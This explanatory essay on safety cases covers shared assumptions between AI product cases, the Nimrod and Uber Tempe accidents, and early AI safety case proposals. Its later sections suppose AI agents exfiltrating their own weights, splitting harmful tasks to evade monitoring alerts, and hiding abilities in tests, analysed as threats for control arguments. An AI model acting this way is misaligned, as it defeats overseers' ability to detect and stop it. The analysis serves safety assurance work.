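All three cases are sound if the monitoring claim and the three separate parts are sound, which has a probability of 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.913. All three fail if the monitoring claim fails, which has a probability of 0.03. They could also all fail for separate reasons, but that adds less than 0.00001.

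Someone who read only the coding agent's case would calculate that it is sound with probability 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.951, and unsound with probability 0.049. If they assumed the other two cases were equally good and failed independently, they would put the chance of all three failing at 0.049³, or about 0.00012.

| | With one shared monitoring claim | If the cases failed independently |
|---|---|---|
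| A given case is sound | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| All three are sound | 0.913 | 0.859 |
| All three fail together | 0.030 | 0.00012 |

With a shared monitoring claim, all three cases are about 250 times as likely to fail together. They are also more likely to be sound together, because failures that would otherwise happen separately tend to coincide. A board that considered only the chance of all three cases being sound would therefore prefer one monitoring team to three separate teams of the same quality. But if the single team failed, Larkmoor would have no product it could confidently keep running and might have to handle three emergencies at once.

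The calculation assumes that a case is unsound if any one part fails, that the three separate parts and the monitoring claim fail independently, and that the cases share only monitoring. The last assumption is doubtful because Larkmoor's cases also share their authors and perhaps a model, which makes the separate parts more likely to fail together.

The board also has to consider the two sums together. An unsound case fails to show that a product is safe enough, though the product may still be safe. But suppose each product would have a 100 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident if the monitoring claim were false. The products' total risk then has a 97 percent chance of being at most 6 in 10,000 and a 3 percent chance of being as high as 300 in 10,000. The average, 0.97 × 6 + 0.03 × 300, is about 15 in 10,000, which is above the company's limit. Most of that average comes from the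 possibility that the argument is wrong.

### The dispute over such numbers

A real reviewer would need a way to arrive at the figures of 98 and 97 percent, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can reliably calculate confidence in an argument. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposed methods. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then looked for a case, often a variation on the same example, where the method gave an implausible answer. They found such a case for nine of the twelve methods. For two of the other three, they had not reproduced the published example.

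One of the methods calculates confidence in a conclusion as a weighted average of confidence in the claims beneath it. In its published example, confidence that a computation is correct depends on confidence in the specification and in a proof about the software. If the two have equal weight, and the proof is certainly right but the specification is certainly wrong, the average is 50 percent, even though the software will reliably do the wrong thing. Larkmoor's calculation multiplies the probabilities, so it gives zero if any necessary claim is certainly false.

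Graydon and Holloway object more broadly that the inventors of these methods rarely tested them. The inventors usually gave one worked example with a plausible answer, which does not show that the method will give a good answer elsewhere. Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses such a method to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. They also worry that the appearance of mathematical rigour could lead people to trust a meaningless result.

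Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby are more optimistic. Assurance 2.0, their approach to writing and testing assurance cases, uses elementary probability to combine confidence in different claims. Whoever writes the case must consider how far the claims depend on one another. If this is unknown, the calculation can assume the worst possible dependence. For Larkmoor, the separate doubts add up to 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02, or 0.09, so all three cases are sound with a probability of at least 0.91 however their failures are related. This is very close to the earlier figure of 0.913, whereas the figure of 0.00012 depends entirely on assuming independence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that their method avoids the implausible results that Graydon and Holloway found in other methods.

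In Assurance 2.0, authors look for defeaters, or objections to the argument, before they rely on a number. If someone objects that the monitoring team may miss a dangerous action, the author must show that the objection is mistaken, change the argument or the system to deal with it, or record it as a remaining doubt and explain why it is small enough to accept. The aim is a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the developer controls them. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, so Larkmoor would have to rely heavily on safeguards outside the model, such as limits on which computers the coding agent can reach.

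Bloomfield and Rushby answer the complaint about arithmetic well, but their answer does not settle where the inputs come from. If the reviewers are too confident in the monitoring team, the result will carry their mistake even if the calculation is correct. Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence from real decisions is particularly hard to meet for AI, because developers have written few safety cases and have had little time to see which ones were wrong.

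Larkmoor can still use the numbers to decide what to check first. If its reviewers halve the doubt about each product's separate part, from 0.02 to 0.01, the chance that all three cases fail together stays at about 0.03. If they halve the doubt about monitoring, that chance falls to 0.015. If they had started with 90 percent confidence in monitoring, the chance would be 0.10, and the monitoring claim would still be the first to check. The board would be much less justified in using the 0.913 result to approve a launch.

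### Reopening a case

A contract is correct only for the arguments and systems as they were when it was written. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, point out that new rules, new evidence and design changes can all challenge a safety case during a system's life. Each time, somebody must work out which parts of the argument the challenge affects. Contracts make this easier by recording which modules depend on each other.

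If Larkmoor rewrites a filter in the coding agent and the agent's case can still support the same public claim under the same conditions, the agent's team needs to revise only its own module. Kelly calls this a local change.

If the coding agent can now take instructions directly from the chat assistant, the team must also review the module about interactions. They can leave the chat assistant's case unchanged only if the interaction module still provides the same guarantees to it. A new monitoring system for all three products would mean checking all three cases, since each relies on monitoring, and perhaps the company's top claim. Kelly recommends that engineers try out likely changes like these on paper before they decide how to divide a case. If most of the changes would affect many modules, the boundaries are probably in the wrong places.

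A system's case can fail even when the contract it relies on is still met. The old monitoring system might have shown staff the coding agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and staff might have needed the reasoning to recognise dangerous work. If the contract requires only that a person read each alert within an hour, the team could meet it with a new system that omits the reasoning. The coding agent's case would then fail, but nobody would have a reason to reopen it. The contract specifies a result, as Kelly advised, but it doesn't require that staff be able to recognise dangerous work.

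A new defeater can also affect several cases even when the systems have not changed. Suppose testers discover that the coding agent can divide a harmful task into small steps, none of which triggers an alert. The logs are still valid evidence that the team reads every alert within an hour, but it does not follow that the team will notice harmful work. GSN lets a reviewer attach a challenge to that inference and mark it as defeated if the challenge succeeds. The working group warns against attaching the challenge to valid evidence, because it then becomes unclear which other claims are affected.

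When the coding agent's case fails, reviewers should reopen the other cases before anyone knows the cause. Before the failure was discovered, Larkmoor's figures put the chance that the research assistant's case was unsound at about 5 percent. If the reviewers learn only that the coding agent's case has failed, that chance rises to about 62 percent, because the most likely explanation is that the shared monitoring claim has failed. If they then trace the problem to monitoring, all three cases have failed. If they trace it to something specific to the coding agent, the chance returns to about 5 percent and they can close the research assistant's case again.

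When a case is reopened, a named person finds out by a set date whether the defeater applies. The product need not be withdrawn at once, but that person can have it paused in the meantime if the danger is serious. For this to work, Larkmoor needs a list of every module that relies on each shared claim, and someone responsible for telling the modules' authors when the claim changes. The working group also suggests giving a public claim a new identifier if its scope or context changes. An author who still cites the old identifier will then find a broken reference, and will have to read the new claim before using it.

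## Nimrod and Tempe: when the organisation behind a case fails, 2006 to 2026

A contract between two modules helps only if the people on each side read what the other has written. Between 2001 and 2005, three organisations worked on a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). Two of them approved the third's work without reading it properly. Fourteen people later died in a fire that the safety case should have helped to prevent.

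On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, soon after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded, killing everyone aboard.

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concludes in its executive summary (reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*) that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and met a hot duct. The danger had built up over two decades. The manufacturer fitted the original duct in about 1969, the company that succeeded it added an extra air-conditioning system in about 1979, and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling followed in about 1989.

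Safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod's case was the best opportunity to find these flaws, and Haddon-Cave believed that preparing it with proper care would have prevented the accident.

### Three organisations and one unread analysis

BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's makers, carried out the first two phases of the work. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

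BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards marked "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the customer signed off the supposedly complete case during a slide presentation on a warm afternoon.

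The project team could have found the gap by reading the reports carefully. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task, with too little supervision, and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. It later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, then approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

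On paper, this looked like a contractor's analysis with two checks on it. Suppose each organisation, working independently, would miss a given fire hazard one time in ten. The chance that all three would miss it is then one in 1,000. But if two of them only listen to the third's presentation, the chance stays at one in ten. The signatures are the same in both situations, so anyone relying on them needs to know what each signatory read and asked.

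Haddon-Cave also found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so preparing the case became a paperwork exercise.

Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The refuelling equipment had not been permanent for the first 20 of those years. The aircraft were older, and flew more demanding missions from the late 1990s onwards. Fuel had also leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case was not finished until March 2005, so there was time to look again at H73.

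Engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, might have questioned the assumption, but they took no part in writing the case, and Haddon-Cave says that very few knew it existed. The case cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

### The ministry behind the project team

The project team's failures had causes higher up in the ministry. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, reports that after a defence review in 1998, the part of the ministry that supported aircraft in service had to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years. It also went through repeated reorganisations, while operations in Afghanistan and Iraq made heavier demands on the Nimrods.

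Some of the people and offices that might have caught a poor safety case disappeared. The RAF lost its Chief Engineer post and its Inspectorate of Flight Safety, and full airworthiness audits ended. The ministry also removed a level of senior officers from the chain responsible for airworthiness. The Nimrod team's leader told the inquiry that he had felt abandoned after that. He had to deliver cost savings as well as an airworthy fleet. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them.

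A review team had already warned in July 1998 that the Nimrod force had too few people, declining experience and too much work. According to the notes of a meeting that September, officials dismissed the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns from staff at Kinloss ten years later.

A claim that the project team had enough time, skill and supervision to judge BAE Systems' work would have been false for much of the time that work was under way. Such a claim belongs at the organisation level, because a team that supports several aircraft may neglect all of them for the same reason. The team's own assurance that it was coping would have been weak evidence for the claim, and the records of the 1998 warning and of the abolished posts would have been more informative.

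Haddon-Cave rejected the coroner's suggestion that the ministry had a cavalier approach to safety. He thought the problems lay in its structure, culture and procedures. His conclusion makes the accident more relevant to other organisations, because people who care about safety can still sign something they have not read.

### A named owner for each case

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but write them itself, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each aircraft type would have one concise case, owned by the regulator and backed by a single register of risks. In a December 2009 statement headed *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for an independent airworthiness authority.

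Unlike his proposal, the resulting rules keep the name "safety case" and make the operator, rather than the regulator, the owner of the case. Issue 8 of the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205* requires an "air system safety case" for each aircraft on the military register, except some categories of drone. The case must show that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. A single named official owns the case at any one time.

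While the ministry is buying an aircraft, the person responsible for the programme owns its safety case. Ownership passes to the officer in charge of operating the aircraft, the operating duty holder, before flying it in service puts anyone's life at risk. At least once a year, the duty holder must personally state that every risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and list any areas of concern. For civilian operators, an accountable manager does the same job.

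A named owner makes it harder for a contractor, a project team and an adviser to leave the thinking to one another. But one person cannot check a whole aircraft, so the owner must tell the heads of supporting organisations, such as those that run airfields, what the case relies on them to do. They must report any shortcomings that might affect the case.

One type of aircraft can have several cases with different owners. Suppose the air force sends an aircraft to a contractor for maintenance, and the contractor flies it to test the work. The contractor needs a case for those test flights, and that case may rely heavily on the air force's case for the aircraft. The air force's case in turn includes claims about the contractor's maintenance. Under the rule, both owners should record what each depends on and have a reliable way to warn each other of weaknesses. This is much like a contract between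 modules, except that it also specifies communication between people.

In some cases, most of the argument may be about the organisation. For an aircraft in ordinary service, the owner might rely on thorough evidence about the equipment and assume that any qualified crew can fly it. While an aircraft is still under development, that evidence may be incomplete, so the owner may argue instead from the skill of the test crew, controlled conditions and the process for approving each trial. AI developers training a new model are in a similar position until they have test results for it.

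Progress has been uneven. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation*, from February 2019, reported that recent audits had found the development and use of air system safety cases "poorly defined and understood", especially during purchasing. Many cases were still mainly about equipment. The authority responded by requiring cases from the earliest stage of a project. Its model of a good case has five elements: a defined context, managed hazards, compliance with regulations, reasons for confidence in the case and an effective safety management system. The safety management system produces much of the evidence for the other four.

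The Military Aviation Authority's *Transitional Arrangements of the RA 1200 Series* (2022) removed the requirement for annual independent assurance of a live case. The duty holder now carries out the annual assurance, although a case still needs an independent check before the aircraft enters service. A duty holder can come to regard a fuel leak as normal in any year of an aircraft's life, and then needs somebody else to question it. This is true even though the duty holder may well know the aircraft better than a visiting assessor, and QinetiQ's role shows that an adviser's independence guarantees little.

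### Whether a safety case encourages the wrong search

After Nimrod, critics asked whether bad organisations had misused safety cases or whether safety cases had made the organisations worse. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument for the second view in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that supports them, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A regulator who reads their argument may then start to think the same way.

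The Nimrod illustrates her point. Someone asked to show that the aircraft is safe can start with its 30 years of flying, and may never have a reason to open the file on H73. Someone using the same documents to work out how it might catch fire is more likely to start with fuel and hot pipes.

Haddon-Cave similarly listed, among a dozen faults in military safety cases, a tendency to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be. He also warned that engineers who draw an argument in GSN can let the desired answer determine the logic. Kelly had already warned about the notation in 2008, when he included the "illusion of pictures" among seven traps. In this trap, coloured diagrams make people more confident than the argument justifies. Another was the "apologetic" case, in which the writers explain away a known weakness because redesigning the system would cost too much.

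Changing the top claim could help. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid recommended arguing that the risks are controlled and stating where more work is needed, instead of claiming that the system is safe. An honest conclusion from BAE Systems would then have been that 40 percent of the hazards were still open, which would have been hard to approve quickly.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates than others. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper, reports that this statement drew particular attention to the paper during a mainly American debate about offshore safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules and Britain introduced safety cases offshore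 in response to a disaster. It would be more useful to compare similar rigs with and without safety cases.

Her argument about bias is stronger than her argument about accident rates. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at York, reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that people write a case only after development has finished. But they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible.

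Other engineers doubt that safety cases make the bias worse. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes*, asked why, if the problem was so serious, it did not affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator. Another contributor, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment under both safety-case and rule-based regimes. He or she had seen no systematic difference in how assessors approached it. This is one person's experience, and assessors who share a bias may not notice it, but it suggests that replacing safety cases with a list of rules would not remove the problem.

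The problems with outsourcing and auditing that Haddon-Cave criticised had appeared in the rail industry, under a different regulator, well before Nimrod. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a senior railway inspector said that having consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. Despite his criticisms, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and his remedies mostly concerned who writes them and how.

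### Few experiments on reviewers

Few controlled studies have tested whether reviewers find flaws in safety cases. Safety cases are not unusual in this respect, because, as Habli and colleagues point out, nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. Graydon and Holloway complain that the inventors of confidence calculations rarely tested them, and the same complaint applies to reviewing.

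It would not be very difficult to run a good test of Leveson's view that the question reviewers are asked affects what they look for. Researchers could take a real case and plant ten faults in it, such as a missing hazard, an outdated test result or a claim that does not follow from its evidence. They could then divide 60 engineers at random into two groups. One group would decide whether the case was good enough to approve. The other would assume that the system had already caused an accident and try to explain how. The researchers would count how many planted faults each group found and how often each group objected to something that was sound. If the second group found seven faults and the first only four, with few false alarms, that would support Leveson's view.

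*Unsafe at any AUC*, a 2026 paper by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, cites experiments on group discussions in which researchers assigned someone to argue against the group. This had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or the others regarded it as a formality. If the same holds for safety cases, an organisation that appoints a reviewer to criticise its own may get less from the arrangement than it expects. Kroll and colleagues think that critics also need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. These conditions are not sufficient, because QinetiQ could have read BAE Systems' reports and refused to sign, but did neither.

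### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, published its findings in November 2019.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed it lost the history it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's computer was driving. It relied instead on the test driver to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

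The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its test drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the inattention that develops when a machine usually works. It attributed all these failures to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving division.

This conclusion rested on how the division managed safety. It had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system for its tests.

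Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023 and received three years' probation. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes her as a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. The paper argues that people are generally poor backups for automation, because they lose track of what is happening when they are not in control. This does not absolve the driver. But if Uber had written a safety argument, it would have had to claim that one person could stay alert for hours beside a computer that usually needed no help. Uber could have tested that claim using its own video recordings.

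Uber's lack of a safety plan was part of the problem. The Nimrod had a plan, a safety case and an independent adviser, but its managers made a similar mistake by relying on somebody else to catch a danger without checking that they could.

### Vehicle cases that include the company

In April 2020 the standards body UL published UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It requires a safety case covering the vehicle's whole life and the maker's safety culture. The standard does not specify how safe a vehicle must be or which tests to run. It contains long lists of things people writing the safety case must consider, including common mistakes, which partly answers the concern that they will look only for favourable evidence. It also requires an independent assessment.

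Under UL 4600, companies also choose measurements that would show if a claim in the case had become false. Suppose Uber had claimed that its test drivers watched the road. It could have sampled an hour of video from each driver every week and set a limit of ten seconds per hour for looking at a phone. If drivers exceeded the limit, the claim would have failed, even if no car had hit anybody. Unlike a policy against phones alone, this would have produced evidence about what drivers actually did.

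After the crash, Uber's self-driving division published a safety case framework. Aurora, another self-driving company, bought the division in January 2021 and published its own framework that year. The top claim in Aurora's framework is that the company's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims beneath it are that the vehicles drive proficiently, respond safely to faults and withstand misuse or attack, that the company keeps improving their safety, and that the enterprise as a whole is trustworthy. The last two are largely about Aurora's organisation, including its safety culture and safety management system. Like Cullen's offshore rules, the framework includes claims about the company in the safety case for what it operates.

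In 2023 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, described an approach that aims to show the absence of unreasonable risk. It considers hazards from the vehicle's design, its behaviour on the road and its operation in service. Waymo also assesses the credibility of the case itself, checking whether the argument is reasonable and whether the evidence for each part is good enough. That assessment could expose an unread report, provided the assessors can send the case back. Like Aurora's framework, it is still largely the company's judgement of its own work.

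European and many Asian countries involve an outside authority, under rules from the United Nations' vehicle forum. Under UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, an authority first audits the carmaker's management system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker can then apply for approval of a vehicle type, and must show that it has dealt with that type's risks. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, also combines an audit of the maker's safety management with an assessment and tests of the vehicle.

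A maker's cybersecurity certificate is a shared assumption of every vehicle approval that depends on it, so an authority that withdraws the certificate may also withdraw the affected approvals. The rules therefore provide the link that Larkmoor's reviewers would otherwise have to record themselves. But an auditor can confirm that a maker has a procedure for investigating faults without establishing that its engineers have enough time to follow it, and the Nimrod team did not follow the safety management plan it had.

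The same forum aimed to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026. The drafts combined an audit of the maker's safety management system with an assessment of its safety case, tests of the vehicle and monitoring after sale. Under the forum's normal timetable, a regulation adopted that month would not take effect before early 2027. The United States has no equivalent approval system, and makers there certify their own vehicles.

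### Whether a good safety culture can be a claim

UL 4600 and Aurora's framework both require an argument about culture. Investigators blamed culture for the death in Tempe and, in part, for the loss of XV230, but they did so after the accidents, when they knew which omissions had mattered. A company has to make its case beforehand, and many companies that never have an accident have also cut jobs or left a safety post vacant.

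*Unsafe at any AUC* describes culture as something that affects which actions people regard as legitimate. Culture does not reduce risk by a predictable amount, as a better brake might. It may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, for example, but the junior pilot still has to do it. In 1986, engineers were able to warn against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, but managers launched it anyway.

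Documents are similarly difficult to use as evidence of safety culture. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the term "paperwork culture" for an organisation whose staff spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and little time making anything safe, and gives the Nimrod as its example. Such an organisation would probably supply many documents if a regulator asked for evidence of its safety culture.

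"We have a good safety culture" is therefore a poor claim, because almost anything can count as evidence for it. A company can instead make narrower claims about what people do, and choose ones that would have been false before a known accident. The table gives examples based on the failures at the Ministry of Defence, Uber and NASA.

| Claim | Possible evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
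| The people who approved the case had read it | Their written questions, with the answers | They may have asked only easy ones |
| Operators helped to find the hazards | Hazards that the company added or changed on their advice | Managers may have chosen agreeable operators |
| Supervisors know how test drivers behave | Random samples of video | Drivers may know when sampling takes place |
| A serious warning can stop a launch | Launches that managers delayed, with the reasons | Managers may have delayed only unimportant ones |

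None of this evidence is conclusive, but it is more informative than a staff survey, which managers can influence by telling people what counts as a good answer. An outsider can also interview the people involved and look for a decision that went the other way.

The last claim in the table deserves the most attention. *Unsafe at any AUC* distinguishes between letting people raise a concern and agreeing in advance that a certain kind of concern will be decisive. Its example is the engineers who keep large websites running. They agree with management how much downtime is acceptable, and once a service exceeds the limit, new features have to wait. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The paper notes that this works partly because reliability is good for business in the long run. A limit on catastrophic risk may force a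 company to give up a launch for no visible benefit, so its managers have more reason to override it.

Larkmoor could set a similar limit on monitoring. Before a launch, it would agree to pause the coding agent if staff take more than an hour to read a serious alert on two days in a month. A reviewer could later compare the logs with the pauses. If the team missed the limit five times and Larkmoor never paused the agent, the rule has failed, whatever employees think of the culture. The reviewer should also check whether anyone changed the limit after a bad result. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a similar change at Silicon Valley Bank, about two and a half years before the bank collapsed. Its risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model.

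Larkmoor's safer option is to use evidence about culture to decide how far to trust the rest of the case. Lowering the coding agent's estimated risk because that evidence is good would be a mistake, since nobody knows how much to lower it. If nobody outside the monitoring team has read its records, or if managers have ignored every limit they agreed to, reviewers have a defeater for any claim that depends on that team's word. Even if the records are good, the company still has to show that the coding agent is safe enough.

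## The first safety cases proposed for AI models, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, several proposals asked AI developers to show that their systems were safe, but gave little detail about what they would have to show. A bill in California, for example, called for a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous capabilities. In March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) found such requirements too vague in *Safety Cases*, and borrowed a more definite one from British industry. Two more proposals followed that year, and AISI made safety cases part of its research agenda.

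These papers cover AI models at length and the companies that build them in less detail. They differ on where the company belongs in the argument.

### One deployment and its parts

Clymer and colleagues begin with everything a developer wants to deploy, which they call the "macrosystem". It includes people as well as AI models and ordinary software. Their example is OpenAI's millions of copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing what the deployment covers. The safety case therefore covers part of the company. Larkmoor's macrosystem could be all three of its products plus the monitoring team. It could also include its engineers' use of an unreleased model, because the paper counts internal use as deployment. The method does not cover training, although Clymer and colleagues thought developers could adapt it to do so.

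The top claim is that the macrosystem has less than a certain chance, such as 0.1 percent, of causing a catastrophe during a stated period. The developer first replaces "catastrophe" with specific events, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without the company's safeguards. Whether an outsider can steal them unaided depends on the thief and the company's security, not on the model. The paper suggests that outside auditors test this security by trying to break in.

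The developer then turns to the models. Because nobody can test millions of copies together, it divides the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one copy of the coding agent and the program that checks its output. It argues first that each subsystem is unlikely to cause a catastrophe alone, and then that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

The second of these arguments serves the same purpose as Kelly's module for interactions, but the interactions are much harder to list. Many copies might attack at once, before staff could respond. Copies that help to run hospitals or power grids might all stop work. A malicious prompt might also spread from copy to copy like a computer virus. The paper proposes giving the same research task to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies to measure how much they gain from working together, and watching for messages they should not be sending. It acknowledges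 that copies might hide their abilities in such a test, but suggests that checking a random sample of the work would expose the worst cases.

### Four families of argument

The paper describes four families of argument that a developer can use to argue that a single subsystem is safe, and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is a baby (*inability*), because he is in jail (*control*), because he does not steal (*trustworthiness*), or because the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (*deference*). In a deference argument about AI, an AI adviser would vouch for the subsystem. The paper predicted that developers would move through the families in the order listed as models became more capable.

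For an inability argument about the coding agent, a red team would first work out how somebody could use it to cause a catastrophe. Trying this directly would be dangerous, so the team designs harmless substitute tasks. For instance, the paper suggests testing whether a model could copy itself across the internet and earn the money to keep running by asking it to open an account on a website for paid piecework. The team also trains the model on human demonstrations of the task, in case it has an ability that ordinary prompting does not bring out. If the model still fails by a wide margin, the developer has some evidence that it could not do the dangerous version.

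In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that existing models, meaning GPT-4 and its contemporaries, seemed incapable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting. They rated sixteen safety arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very capable models, and none got full marks on all three. They considered capability tests strong evidence, but only for a time, because a model able to do half of a large economy's mental work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. In October, Buhl and colleagues likewise expected arguments that a model is incapable of causing harm to become less central in the long run.

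All four families of argument depend partly on the developer. An inability argument is limited by what the red team thinks to test. A control argument needs secure model weights and usually people who respond to alarms. A trustworthiness argument can fail if testers put less effort than the public will into finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Before anyone can defer to an AI adviser, someone must show that its judgement is at least as reliable as a human decision-maker's.

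### What the company does after a near miss

The paper's most useful claim about the developer concerns its "response policy", which is what the developer does after catching a model attempting something catastrophic. Suppose Larkmoor's coding agent might try to send its own weights to an outside server. In tests, 1 percent of attempts succeed, the monitoring team catches 19 percent, and the other 80 percent fail unnoticed.

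If Larkmoor shuts down every copy after the first catch, the agent can succeed only if a success comes before a catch. The unnoticed failures merely postpone the result, so the paper gives the chance as:

P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)] = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.19) = 5 percent

If there is a 1 percent chance that the agent makes any attempt, the overall chance of success is 0.05 percent, which is within the paper's example limit of 0.1 percent.

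Now suppose Larkmoor's managers explain away the first two catches and shut the agent down only after the third. If we ignore the unnoticed failures, each attempt has a 95 percent chance of being caught. The chance of three catches before any success is therefore 0.95³, or about 86 percent. The agent succeeds in the other 14 percent of cases, which raises the overall chance to about 0.14 percent, above the limit.

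The two calculations involve the same agent but differ in how its managers react to bad news, which laboratory tests of the agent do not measure. A case that uses the 5 percent figure therefore needs evidence about the managers, such as what they did the last time the monitoring team caught something. The formula also treats attempts as independent. The paper notes that a model could learn from failures nobody noticed, and suggests letting it practise before anyone measures its success rate.

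The paper describes a strict policy in which a catch, as a near miss, automatically reopens the safety case, and the developer withdraws all its AI systems until somebody approves the case again. The paper also calls for outside auditors to keep checking the case after approval, so that a regulator can revoke the approval if new evidence invalidates the case.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" also recommends a "risk case" alongside the safety case, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. The regulator would read both cases and ideally hear the two sides in person, as if the system were on trial. The risk case directly responds to Leveson's concern about confirmation bias by making it somebody's job to find faults. Regulators might have to pay for it, because the paper recommends putting at least as much expert effort into the risk case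 as into the safety case.

### The company as author and reviewer

Buhl and colleagues leave questions about the company as a whole to its safety framework. A system's safety case includes information about the company mainly as evidence, such as documents about its governance or its plans for responding to incidents. In their sketch of a safety case, an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. Larkmoor would have to add a claim that this person has time to read the flags.

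In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, one team writes the safety case, another evaluates it, and senior managers base their decision on it. An independent outsider can also review the case, and the final decision may belong to a board or a regulator. At Larkmoor, where the same few people wrote all three cases, this would require a second team. That team should be able to send a case back, since QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case showed that a reviewer who approves work without reading it adds little.

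The developer also has to state which changes would make a case out of date. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new case. The developer should also review the case at regular intervals or after events such as the discovery of a new jailbreak. Between reviews, it should keep tracking the numbers on which the case depends, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

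Buhl and colleagues preferred safety cases to detailed rules written by regulators for the most advanced models, because the technology changes quickly, developers know more about it than regulators do, and only a few wealthy companies would bear the cost. They acknowledged that reviewing a case takes more judgement than checking a rule, which leaves more room for inconsistency and for favours to the industry. They advised decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust, but wanted developers to start writing them because practice would improve the methods.

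### A limit on everything a developer does

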